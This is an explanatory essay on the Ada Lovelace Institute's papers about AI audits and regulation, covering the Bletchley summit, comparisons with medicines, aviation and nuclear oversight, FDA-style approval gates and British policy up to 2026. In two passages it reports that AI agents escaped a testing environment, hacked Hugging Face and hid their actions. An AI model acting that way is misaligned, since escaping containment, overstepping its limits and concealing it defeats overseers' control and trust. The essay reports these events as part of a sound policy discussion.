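# The Ada Lovelace Institute on AI audits and safety lessons from other regulated sectors

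## The Institute, the Bletchley summit and the dispute over what "AI safety" means

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. Two of its papers are about how anyone outside an AI company can find out whether the company's product is safe and fair, and who should have the power to make the company fix it. In *Code and conduct* (June 2024), the Institute drew lessons for auditors from a New York City law on hiring software. In *Mission critical*, a briefing from the last days of October 2023, it argued that governments should regulate AI about as firmly as they regulate medicines, aviation and nuclear power. It wrote the briefing for the AI Safety Summit that the UK Government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and much of the argument depends on what British ministers had already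 decided to do about AI that year and what they had decided to leave alone.

### Origins and funding

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, set up the Institute in early 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. The Foundation announced the plan while newspapers were widely covering Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data, and in the same month that a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time. Colette Bowe, one of its trustees, said that the public often gets to scrutinise such technology only after something has gone wrong, and hoped that the Institute would start public discussion earlier. The founding partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the trade association for British technology companies.

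The Institute's page *Our funders* names the Nuffield Foundation as its funder and lists additional money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and the philanthropic organisation Luminate. The Institute describes itself as independent of government, universities and the private sector. Its stated mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. It has no power to inspect or regulate anyone, so any influence it has comes from research and persuasion. Its 2018 remit was largely about ethics and good practice, but by 2023 it was asking for legislation.

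### British policy in 2023

On 29 March 2023, the Government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields, with no new AI regulator. AI systems should be safe and secure, be suitably open and explainable, and treat people fairly; someone should be accountable for them; and people should be able to contest harmful decisions and have them put right. Ministers chose not to put the principles into law at first, so regulators would have no new legal duty to apply them and no new powers to do so. Ministers expected to add a duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, but might not do so if the voluntary arrangement seemed to work.

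The reasoning was that risk lies more in how a technology is used than in the technology itself. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, gave the example of a chatbot, which poses a different kind of risk when it gives medical advice than when it summarises a long article. A regulator that knows its sector can tell these risks apart. Donelan also thought that early legislation would burden businesses and quickly become outdated.

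Under statutory regulation, a public body makes and enforces rules using powers granted by an Act of Parliament, while under self-regulation, companies agree to standards that the law does not require. The white paper's approach fell between the two. Some regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, already had statutory powers, but the AI principles added nothing to those powers, and some parts of the economy had no regulator to apply the principles.

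That last gap was one of the Institute's main complaints in *Regulating AI in the UK*, its response to the white paper, published on 18 July 2023. The Institute made 18 recommendations under three tests, coverage, capability and urgency. On coverage, it said that no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment, that oversight of policing and education is uneven, and that central government departments often go without direct regulation even when they use AI to administer benefits. It suggested an AI ombudsman, a single office to which people harmed by an AI system could complain. On capability, it wanted Parliament to oblige regulators to follow the principles and report on their progress, since they could meet a bare duty to "have regard" with a brief mention in a strategy document. It also asked for much more funding, noting that regulators in fields such as civil aviation and nuclear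 power spend tens of millions of pounds a year or more.

The test of urgency was mostly about foundation models, which are AI models that can do a wide range of tasks and on which other products are built. The usual example in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4, which powered a version of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Many British regulators tend to look at a technology where somebody sells or uses it, but the company best able to correct a fault in a foundation model may be several steps further up the supply chain. The Institute therefore wanted powers over developers that apply before a product goes into use (ex ante), as well as the more familiar powers to act once it is in use (ex post). Among other things, it proposed requiring developers to tell the Government when they begin a large training run.

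In one of its less noticed recommendations, the Institute supported a market in AI assurance, which covers audits and other methods of showing that a system can be trusted. But it warned that the market was still young and could become a point of failure if policymakers overestimated it.

Alongside the white paper, the Government was building its own technical expertise. It gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth, an investor, would run it and report directly to the Prime Minister. On 7 September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name recognised its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems. The *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* gave a reason for public testing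 that the Institute could have given too, which was that unless a neutral third party developed the evaluations, AI companies would be marking their own homework.

### The agenda and the objections to it

The Government named the summit's two main subjects in *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023). The first was misuse, for example a criminal or terrorist using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control, where advanced systems stop acting in line with human intentions. Both concerned "frontier AI", the Government's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

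Officials chose this focus partly because they thought that a small set of serious harms was most likely to come from the frontier, that these harms were new, and that no country could deal with them alone. They wrote that bias, misinformation and job losses mattered too, but that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and other forums were already working on them, as was the UK through its white paper. They also thought a two-day meeting of around 100 people needed a narrow subject to agree on anything. The Institute partly conceded this last point, writing in *Mission critical* that nobody could expect the summit to address every angle of AI governance.

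The UK Government noted that "AI safety" had no agreed definition and offered a very wide one: the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental and whether physical, psychological or economic. The Institute would have had little reason to object to this definition. It objected to the move from the wide definition to a narrow agenda, and in particular to the assurance that existing processes would deal with the remaining harms. In Britain the main process was a white paper that gave regulators no new powers, and the Institute had listed its gaps in July.

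Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle of the Institute had made the case for a broad agenda that September in *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (2023). They argued that risk depends heavily on the setting in which a model is used, not only on its technical capability. A system far behind the frontier can do harm if an organisation puts it to a new use without testing it there. Software that sifts job applications is one example. They added that there was no agreed way to decide which models count as frontier, and that the frontier moves, which makes it a poor basis for a rule.

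Their colleague Andrew Strait had been blunter in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that lets existing models escape regulation. He was responding to a definition from four AI companies, which covered only models that exceed the best existing ones. The Government's later wording, "match or exceed", also covers the leading models already on sale. This partly answered his objection about existing models, but the threshold would still move as models improved.

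The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made an academic version of the criticism in "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in the journal *Science*. *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a note from Lazar's research group, presents the editorial as an argument for "sociotechnical" safety, which means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, rather than the technology alone. The Institute cited the editorial in *Mission critical* for the point that many risks come from how a particular system functions in use.

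The Institute thought that attention to present harms does not take away from work on extreme ones, because testing before release and clear accountability for developers help with both. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, the safety researchers Brauner and Chan similarly held that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent the worst outcomes. This seems right about legal tools, such as powers to demand information, but less obviously right about expertise. People who can judge whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen can seldom judge whether a hiring tool disadvantages older women, and at some point whoever sets the budget has to choose between the two kinds of expert.

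The broader discussion that critics wanted took place mostly outside Bletchley Park. The AI Fringe, a series of events in London and around the country from 30 October to 3 November, brought together companies, academics, charities and a panel of members of the public. Its organisers presented it as a complement to the summit rather than a protest. The Institute edited the civil society chapter of the resulting paper. Contributors to the chapter wrote that voluntary codes like those suggested at the summit do not make companies put safety first.

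### Who attended, and what the summit produced

The Institute was active both inside and outside the summit. The Government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists it among 46 academic and civil society organisations, but officials last updated the list the day before the summit opened, so it shows only that the Institute was expected. The *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) of 1 November is better evidence that it took part, because the Institute and 11 other signatories, including Nelson, wrote as participants. They asked for enforceable rules instead of voluntary measures, and cited the life sciences, car and aerospace industries as evidence that regulation and innovation can go together.

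The summit's most visible result was the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement to Parliament a week later, puts the number of signatory governments at 28. Participants also backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. The Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that the companies present agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, and that governments agreed to develop the capacity to carry it out.

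The same summary records that participants discussed present harms, and that many wanted governments to tackle them as urgently as frontier risks. One of the eight roundtables on the first day dealt with AI's effects on society. In another, which Donelan chaired, participants concluded that company safety policies are a baseline and do not replace government regulation, as the Government reported in *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023). The charge that the summit ignored present harms is therefore too strong, but critics could fairly say that the main commitments all concerned the frontier and that none had the force of law. Participants put off the bolder ideas to later meetings, including the idea that developers should in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before releasing it, which is close to how regulators treat a new medicine.

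Outside assessments of the summit were more positive than the Institute's. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it a substantive contribution to global AI governance. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an essay from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, credited it with moving the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping".

The summit's most durable product was the AI Safety Institute, which Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, announced on 26 October and launched on 2 November, making the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the new body took over the Taskforce's research and evaluations, while the technology department kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services. The institute's remit ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of control. But it did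 not set policy and was not a regulator, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted at the time. It is now called the AI Security Institute and belongs to the Cabinet Office.

How much the public could learn from the AI Safety Institute's tests depended on who set the terms. An audit of an AI system tests it, and often the organisation using it, against a stated criterion such as bias. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own system. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a business relationship with the company, typically as a consultancy it has hired or a customer checking a supplier. A third-party auditor is independent of the company and follows rules the company does not set. The Bletchley testing plan does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because the AI Safety Institute was independent of the developers but tested their models by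 agreement, and no British law obliged a developer to submit one.

### The papers and their dates

*Code and conduct* came out in June 2024, though readers often group it with the Institute's work of late 2023. Much of the research dates from then, as it ran from June 2023 to January 2024, and New York began enforcing its law in July 2023. The paper followed *Safe before sale*, one of two longer studies in which the Institute developed the comparisons that *Mission critical* only sketches.

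- **October 2023:** *Mission critical*, the pre-summit briefing on lessons from other regulated sectors.
- **December 2023:** *Safe before sale*, on what AI regulation could take from the US Food and Drug Administration.
- **June 2024:** *Code and conduct*, on New York City's hiring audits and rules for third-party auditing.
- **31 October 2024:** Smakman and Davies's *New rules?* (2024), on the governance of other high-tech sectors.

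## The October 2023 briefing and its case for regulating AI like other critical sectors

*Mission critical*, a paper of about fifteen pages, argues that if AI becomes as important as the summit's organisers assumed, Britain should govern it as thoroughly as it governs medicines, electricity and other things that most people depend on. The Ada Lovelace Institute took this premise from the Government's own forecast and did not claim to know that it would come true.

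### The steps of the argument

The Institute was rather sceptical of that forecast. In 2023 it thought the enthusiasm for AI might mark the start of a historic change or just the peak of a hype cycle. Many systems did well in controlled settings but behaved erratically in real use. One estimate had the computing costs of AI development exceeding US GDP by 2037 if efficiency did not improve. The doubts about technical progress have not held up well. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend. But this progress strengthens the Institute's case, which was conditional on AI advancing.

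The Ada Lovelace Institute then treated AI as possible infrastructure, meaning something that other essential parts of the economy rely on. By late 2023 companies had put foundation models into search engines, office software and the language app Duolingo, and the Government was reportedly testing a chatbot for its main website. Public bodies were using AI in benefit decisions, Home Office risk assessments and police facial recognition. If this continued, a fault in one model could spread to many services at once, and a few companies could control systems that hospitals and benefit offices could not do without. The Institute thought this plausible, "if far from guaranteed".

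The briefing also argues that if AI comes to play a role like that of Britain's existing infrastructure, it needs equally comprehensive and robust governance. In every sector that the Institute looked at, the regulator's powers rest on statute, and the state does not treat self-regulation as enough. The Government had just published safety practices for developers of foundation models, which the Institute welcomed but would not accept as a substitute for law.

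This argument is awkward for ministers, presumably by design. If they tell the public that AI will matter as much as electricity, they will struggle to explain why promises from companies are enough. The white paper offered one possible answer, to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, but the Institute had already objected in July that many regulators lack authority over developers.

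The choice of sectors is a weaker point. The Institute picked ones that Britain regulates heavily, so naturally they all have statutes behind them. Britain has been slower to regulate some other infrastructure. In late November 2026 the Government was still working to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend the cyber security rules for essential services to data centres and managed IT providers (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

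### Regulators' aims and four kinds of harm

Much of the evidence in *Mission critical* consists of the stated aims of eight British regulators. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, aims to make sure medicines and medical devices are safe and effective, and to secure their supply. The Food Standards Agency protects public health and consumers' interests. The Financial Conduct Authority protects customers, promotes competition and helps keep the financial system stable. The Office of Rail and Road regulates health and safety on the railways and holds National Highways to account for the state of England's main roads. Ofgem protects gas and electricity customers, especially vulnerable ones, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation has legal authority over safety and security at nuclear sites. Ofcom makes sure people can get phone, broadband and postal services, and protects audiences from harmful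 material.

For aviation, the briefing cites the aims of the Civil Aviation Authority. Besides preventing crashes, the authority wants passengers to have choice, value for money and fair treatment, and it is concerned with security and the environment. It says that countries have to be able to trust each other's safety oversight because aircraft cross borders.

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded from this that regulators seek public trust as well as safety in the narrow sense, and that trust depends on openness, clear accountability and a way to put things right. This supports its complaint about the summit's agenda, because if an aviation regulator's job includes fair treatment of passengers, AI safety can reasonably include fair treatment of job applicants.

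The Institute then sorted AI harms into four kinds and matched each with a harm from another sector and a rule that deals with it. One kind, supply chain harms, comes from making a product. In AI these include poor labour practices, environmental damage and improper use of personal data or other people's intellectual property. The Institute compared them with the danger to staff at nuclear sites, where strict safety rules limit workers' exposure to radiation.

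Accidental harms occur when a product fails or does something unexpected, as when a self-driving car crashes or a hiring system discriminates. The Institute compared these harms with those from medicines that do not work or that damage health. Pre-market approval addresses such harms by barring the sale of a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe and works. A developer may also need good enough results from one phase of testing before starting the next.

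The Institute compares misuse of AI, such as using ChatGPT to produce misinformation, to money laundering. "Know Your Customer" rules require financial institutions to monitor and report on transactions, and those that fail to comply face heavy fines. Systemic harms, such as the concentration of power in a few AI companies, arise even when everything works as intended. The Institute compares these to the greenhouse gas emissions from ordinary gas and electricity supply. Ofgem has a statutory duty to contribute to the 2050 net zero target, and has introduced schemes for renewable electricity, renewable heat and energy efficiency.

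Of the four comparisons, medicines are the closest, because there is a product, a developer and a point before sale when somebody can check the product. The nuclear example is weak. A radiation limit protects workers on a site that an inspector can visit, and it offers little guidance on protecting people whose writing or personal data went into a model. Aviation is not among the four, so the reader never learns how aviation regulators prevent accidents.

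The Institute said that its table of harms did not endorse any particular measure or judge how well the measures worked. The table was meant only to show that governments do not start from nothing. It does show that, but not that these remedies succeed in their own sectors, and a regulator's mission statement is no evidence that the regulator fulfils its mission. In British banking, a statute was evidently not enough to ensure close supervision. Smakman and Davies recounted a year after the briefing that Britain put banking regulation on a statutory footing in 1979, but supervision stayed light and relied heavily on self-regulation until the crash of 2007–8.

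### Powers, resources and information

The Ada Lovelace Institute identified three things that regulators need before any such remedy can work. The first was legal power, and it suggested that Parliament give all regulators a common set of powers over AI:

- to place conditions and penalties on developers before a system goes into use;
- to demand information about a company's people, policies, data and models, and to make the company publish it where appropriate;
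- to require independent audits and evaluations before deployment and, in some cases, monitoring afterwards.

The Institute also wanted legal liability along the whole AI supply chain, so that people harmed by an AI system would have a clear route to redress and companies would have a reason to take care. The audit power would have gone further than the testing agreed at Bletchley Park, because companies could not have refused an audit.

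The Institute did not discuss the difficulty of applying British powers to foreign developers. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A medicines regulator deals with foreign companies by controlling what they sell in its own market. This could work for an AI model sold as a paid service, but it would work much less well for an "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run, and which the committee described as difficult to control after release.

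The Institute argued that the cost of governing AI would probably be of the same order of magnitude as that of regulating other infrastructure, and gave approximate figures for 2022.

| Regulator | Annual revenue or expenditure | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | £154m | 1,102 |
| Ofgem | £142m | 1,187 |
| Civil Aviation Authority | £140m | 1,270 |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | £120m | 1,177 |
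| Food Standards Agency | £100m | 2,945 |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | £90m | 671 |
| Office of Rail and Road | £36m | 336 |

The figures are rough. They mix income with spending and leave out the Financial Conduct Authority, which the Institute used as an example elsewhere. They come to between £100,000 and £140,000 per member of staff for six of the seven regulators, but only about £34,000 for the Food Standards Agency, so one of that agency's numbers may count something different.

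The Institute compared these budgets with the £100 million that the Government had committed to the Frontier AI Taskforce over 18 months. That is about £67 million a year, nearly twice the budget of the rail and road regulator, three-quarters of the nuclear regulator's and a little under half of the Civil Aviation Authority's. By that measure, the Taskforce was not badly funded. It also had less to pay for than the regulators, because it only did research and testing and did not issue licences, inspect sites or enforce rules. The Institute objected that the money was a lump sum, while the regulators have annual budgets. The rest of the work, including the central functions promised in the white paper, had no published cost.

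The last requirement was information about AI developments, for which the Government relied largely on industry. The Institute saw a risk that rules would favour established companies as a result. It proposed an independent body modelled on the Climate Change Committee, which advises the UK and devolved governments under the Climate Change Act 2008. The committee answers to Parliament, has a wide remit and draws on many disciplines, so it can take a longer view than the government of the day.

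The Institute preferred this model to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which others had proposed copying for AI. Governments approve the IPCC's summary reports line by line, and the Institute thought this made the reports cautious. It admitted that both climate bodies rest on a consensus about the danger, and that no such consensus existed for AI. A new body would therefore have to include a wide range of views, and should not become an excuse to delay regulation.

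The Climate Change Committee's effectiveness also depends on the Climate Change Act 2008. According to Smakman and Davies, Britain had non-binding emissions targets before the Act, and they did little to cut emissions. The Act made the targets binding and required the Government to report to Parliament on its progress. It sets no formal penalty for missing a target, but citizens can take the Government to court for breaching the Act. An AI committee without statutory targets would be much weaker than the body the Institute had in mind, even if it had good scientists.

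### Whether to wait for more evidence

A few days before the summit, the Prime Minister made the best-known case against early legislation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that the Government would always presume in favour of innovation as a matter of principle, and that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. Britain would therefore build up its own ability to test AI models before regulating.

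Sunak, like his Taskforce, did not trust AI companies to judge themselves. He said that they were competing to build the best models quickest, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. His views on this were close to the Institute's, but they disagreed about whether the law should require companies to open their models to inspection or the Government could rely on the access companies had already granted.

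The business lobby group CBI (2023) welcomed the speech's promise not to rush but also wanted support for "immediate effective governance". In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the speech's claim of ignorance "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks.

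The Ada Lovelace Institute replied in *Mission critical*, without naming Sunak, that governments already regulate other technologies under uncertainty. It also feared that governments would handle AI as they had handled climate change. Despite decades of evidence that people were causing climate change, they had chosen to treat it as a research question instead of regulating.

In 2024 Smakman and Davies went further, arguing that gathering evidence often requires regulation, so a government that waits for evidence before regulating may never get it. They supported this partly with history. In the 1930s a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulphanilamide, killed American children and led to a new drugs law. The thalidomide scandal led to Britain's Medicines Act 1968, and the banking crash led to stricter rules on capital and reporting. The Climate Change Act was an exception, because Parliament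 designed it to prevent future harm and no single scandal had prompted it.

These histories mostly show that lawmakers act late, after people have been hurt. The way the rules operate is better evidence that regulation produces knowledge. A company that wants to sell a medicine has to run clinical trials because the regulator uses them to decide whether to authorise it. The Bank of England knows something about how large banks would cope in a crisis because it stress-tests them every year. The same study also includes a counterexample, the Yellow Card scheme, which relies on health workers and the public to voluntarily report suspected side effects from medicines. Even so, the regulator can investigate these reports and withdraw the medicine.

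Sunak's argument is a decent reason to avoid detailed technical rules, which may be wrong or soon out of date, but a poor reason to avoid giving regulators powers to demand information, because they would use those powers to understand AI better. He also did not say how much understanding would be enough.

### What Britain did between 2024 and 2026

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new Government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. This was much narrower than the Institute's proposal, but the Government had not introduced legislation for it either by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The closest measure was the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal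 AI-generated content, but they had not yet used the power.

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the entire AI supply chain. The Institute had asked for something close to this three years earlier. In a letter to a Commons committee, also in September, Narayan (2026) said only that the Government was considering the full range of possible interventions.

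The Government became a little more specific on 12 October, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that the Government would consider AI measures through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but British law gave ministers no means to enforce that request.

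On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and it listed ten gaps. The Government had no statutory power to access models. Nobody had to verify companies' safety claims independently or show evidence of safety before release, and liability and redress were inadequate. The Institute's 2023 list had included all four gaps. The committee also found no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a deployment.

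The AI Safety Institute (AISI) changed its name in 2025, but it still has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They thought it was highly effective, though, and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. This is fair evidence for Sunak's approach, since a public body learned a great deal without any new law. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned that AISI's access to unreleased models, which depends on the companies' goodwill, had come under threat.

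The incidents of summer 2026 also showed the limits of relying on developers' goodwill. Rough describes one in which AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and AISI reported others. But Britain had no rules on AI incidents, so a developer that kept quiet would not have broken any.

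In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent on 29 November, AISI's directors gave the Prime Minister a warning that he read out to MPs the next day. According to the transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (Liaison Committee, 2026), they said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although they "remain highly uncertain" about this. Burnham credited Sunak with founding AISI. Yet the letter also counts against Sunak's reasoning, because the experts still did not fully understand the technology after three years of testing, and a government that insisted on full understanding before regulating would still be waiting.

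Burnham responded with four principles for international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories, but he announced no bill to require this. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the companies would go along with it and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham answered that the companies themselves had told him intervention was needed.

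AISI also did not become the independent adviser the Institute had wanted. It is part of the Government and published its letter at the Prime Minister's request, whereas the Climate Change Committee publishes a progress report every year regardless of whether ministers want one.

In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. These sums are hard to compare with the 2023 figures because the announcement gave no separate figure for AISI and did not say how many years the money covered. It also gave no figure for existing regulators, which were supposed to do most of the regulating under the white paper. By October 2024, they had received only "some limited resource support", in the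 words of Smakman and Davies.

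## How far medicines, aviation and nuclear power are good models for AI

*Mission critical* compared AI with medicines but did not describe how a medicines regulator reaches a decision. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop described this in *Safe before sale*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published in December 2023. They studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices in the United States. The FDA was already a popular comparison, but few people had worked out what an FDA-like safety review would involve for a foundation model. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that such a review should be the first priority, and 43 submissions to a US consultation on AI accountability mentioned the agency.

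### How the FDA approves a product

The study draws on published research and interviews with 20 experts. It borrows from drug regulation, but its main example is medical software, because the FDA already regulates some AI as such software and has had to adapt its rules to products that change after sale. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the highest, includes products that support life or guide critical clinical decisions. Only about 2 per cent of medical software is in this class, but the Ada Lovelace Institute thought that foundation models were at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous.

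It illustrated the process with an imaginary AI system that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to take blood.

1. **Discovery and development.** The developer works out the product's risk class, runs internal tests and documents its data and algorithms. The FDA advises on what evidence it will want.
2. **Pre-clinical research.** Drug developers test on animals, and the FDA reviews the results before it allows trials on people. Software usually skips this step.
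3. **Clinical research.** The FDA approves the design of the trial, including its "endpoints", which are the outcomes that will count as evidence of safety and benefit. An independent contractor then runs it. The blood-taking system goes to 15 sites with 50 patients each, and the developer hopes to show 98 per cent accuracy and shorter waiting times.
4. **Review.** FDA staff examine the evidence and may inspect the developer's records and premises. In difficult cases they consult a committee of outside experts, which may include patients.
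5. **Post-market monitoring.** The developer reports harmful incidents and keeps its updates within a plan agreed beforehand. In the example, the FDA checks 1 per cent of patient data every six months. It can issue a recall if something goes wrong.

The developer cannot go past certain points, which the Institute calls approval gates, until the FDA accepts its evidence. A gate works best after a risk can be identified but before it can spread. Gates also put the burden of proof on the developer, which gives it a reason to keep the FDA informed. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the researchers that "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology".

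### What the Institute wanted from AI developers

With a foundation model, it is harder to say where a risk begins. People had reportedly used GPT-4 to write code for phishing, which tricks victims into giving up personal information. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked whether that risk arose in training, when the model learned to write code, or after release, when OpenAI let users make such requests. The answer affects when a regulator should require approval and which company should have to obtain it.

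The Institute made 16 recommendations covering the whole supply chain. Developers would notify a regulator before large training runs and document their models and data. Just before general release, they would need the regulator's approval, based on internal tests, third-party audits and possibly a small supervised trial. High-risk uses would need a second approval. An energy regulator, for instance, could rely on the model's earlier approval and examine only what changes when a company connects it to the power grid. After release, developers would report incidents and near misses, and the regulator could make them restrict or withdraw a model. Fees from larger developers would pay for part of this, as company fees pay for about half of the FDA's budget of roughly $8 billion.

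Nobody in 2023 knew what standard AI systems should have to meet at the first approval gate. The Institute therefore suggested starting with light approval requirements and strong disclosure requirements, then setting firmer thresholds as the regulator learned from developers' disclosures.

Requiring approval before release would still come too late for some risks. The AI agents that broke out of an OpenAI testing environment in the summer of 2026 did their damage during testing, which a rule about sales does not cover. The FDA's control over clinical trials is a closer match for that problem than its control over sales. The Institute's nearest equivalent was advance notice of training runs, which would not by itself let the regulator stop anything.

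The study acknowledges weaknesses in the FDA's approach. The agency mostly checks whether a product does what its maker claims for the patients specified, so it can miss wider harms such as discrimination. Some medical software has underestimated the needs of Black patients because it relied on records of past healthcare spending. A faster route for devices that resemble approved ones has also allowed "predicate creep", where each device is similar to the last but the newest is very different from the original. This would be a serious problem in AI, where developers release new versions of their models every few months.

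Cost is another weakness, since a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can easily afford. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to the European Medicines Agency, which advises smaller companies at reduced fees. The approval rate for these companies rose from 40 per cent in 2016 to 89 per cent in 2020, and the Institute thought this help had contributed. The Institute also worried about the FDA's dependence on industry expertise, as around a quarter of the FDA's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. It acknowledged that it had interviewed few people and that many of them may have already favoured the FDA model.

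### Whether a regulator can approve a general-purpose model

A trial can test the blood-taking robot because its purpose is known, but a foundation model has no single purpose. This was the main objection of the AI Now Institute, a US research institute, in a memo of January 2024. AI Now had brought together experts on the FDA and on AI, including Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute. It thought that FDA methods suit finished applications best. To approve the underlying model, a regulator would have to identify "the universe of possible harms" in advance, which might be intractable. AI Now suggested that financial regulation, which considers risks across a whole system, might be more useful for foundation models.

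The Ada Lovelace Institute had anticipated much of this. It proposed that regulators of foundation models deal with risks that a model carries into every setting, such as help with cyber attacks, and that sector regulators deal with risks that depend on the setting. For harms that nobody had thought of, it relied on exploratory testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

This answers part of the objection well. A regulator can test for the dangers it knows about without listing all the others, and the FDA approves drugs whose rare side effects emerge only later. But an exploratory gate with no pass mark differs considerably from FDA approval. If the regulator cannot say beforehand what result would count as a failure, it will struggle to justify refusing a developer that has handed over everything it asked for, so the gate would work mainly as a disclosure rule.

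In *An FDA for AI?*, a paper for the 2024 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered when approval regulation works. Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments and the government grants a licence based at least partly on the results. They thought it fit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, the risks can spread, and many different actors share in developing and using the technology.

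A pill largely avoids these problems. Its chemical composition is fixed, a trial shows how often the common side effects occur, one patient's reaction does not spread to another, and one company holds the licence. An open-weight AI model has all four problems, because anyone can download it, retrain it and pass it on. A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to regulate, since the developer can still change it or switch it off. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties, and they did not rule out approval permanently.

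Despite its main objection, the AI Now Institute also credited the FDA with making an opaque industry produce knowledge about how drugs work, and thought that documentation rules alone would be a big improvement in AI. It also liked the requirement to show that a product is effective. AI policy had concentrated on harm, but nobody can judge whether a harm is worth accepting without evidence of the benefit. This requirement could be demanding for the seller of a hiring tool, who would have to show that the tool picks better employees. The benefit of a general-purpose model is about as hard to define as its safety.

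Lawmakers have since tried weaker versions of approval. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they do not need a regulator's permission to release them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to the FDA model. It would bar companies from deploying the largest models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. But the models would not have to meet a set safety standard, so the bill is more like the Ada Lovelace Institute's exploratory gate than drug approval.

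### How well the British regimes work

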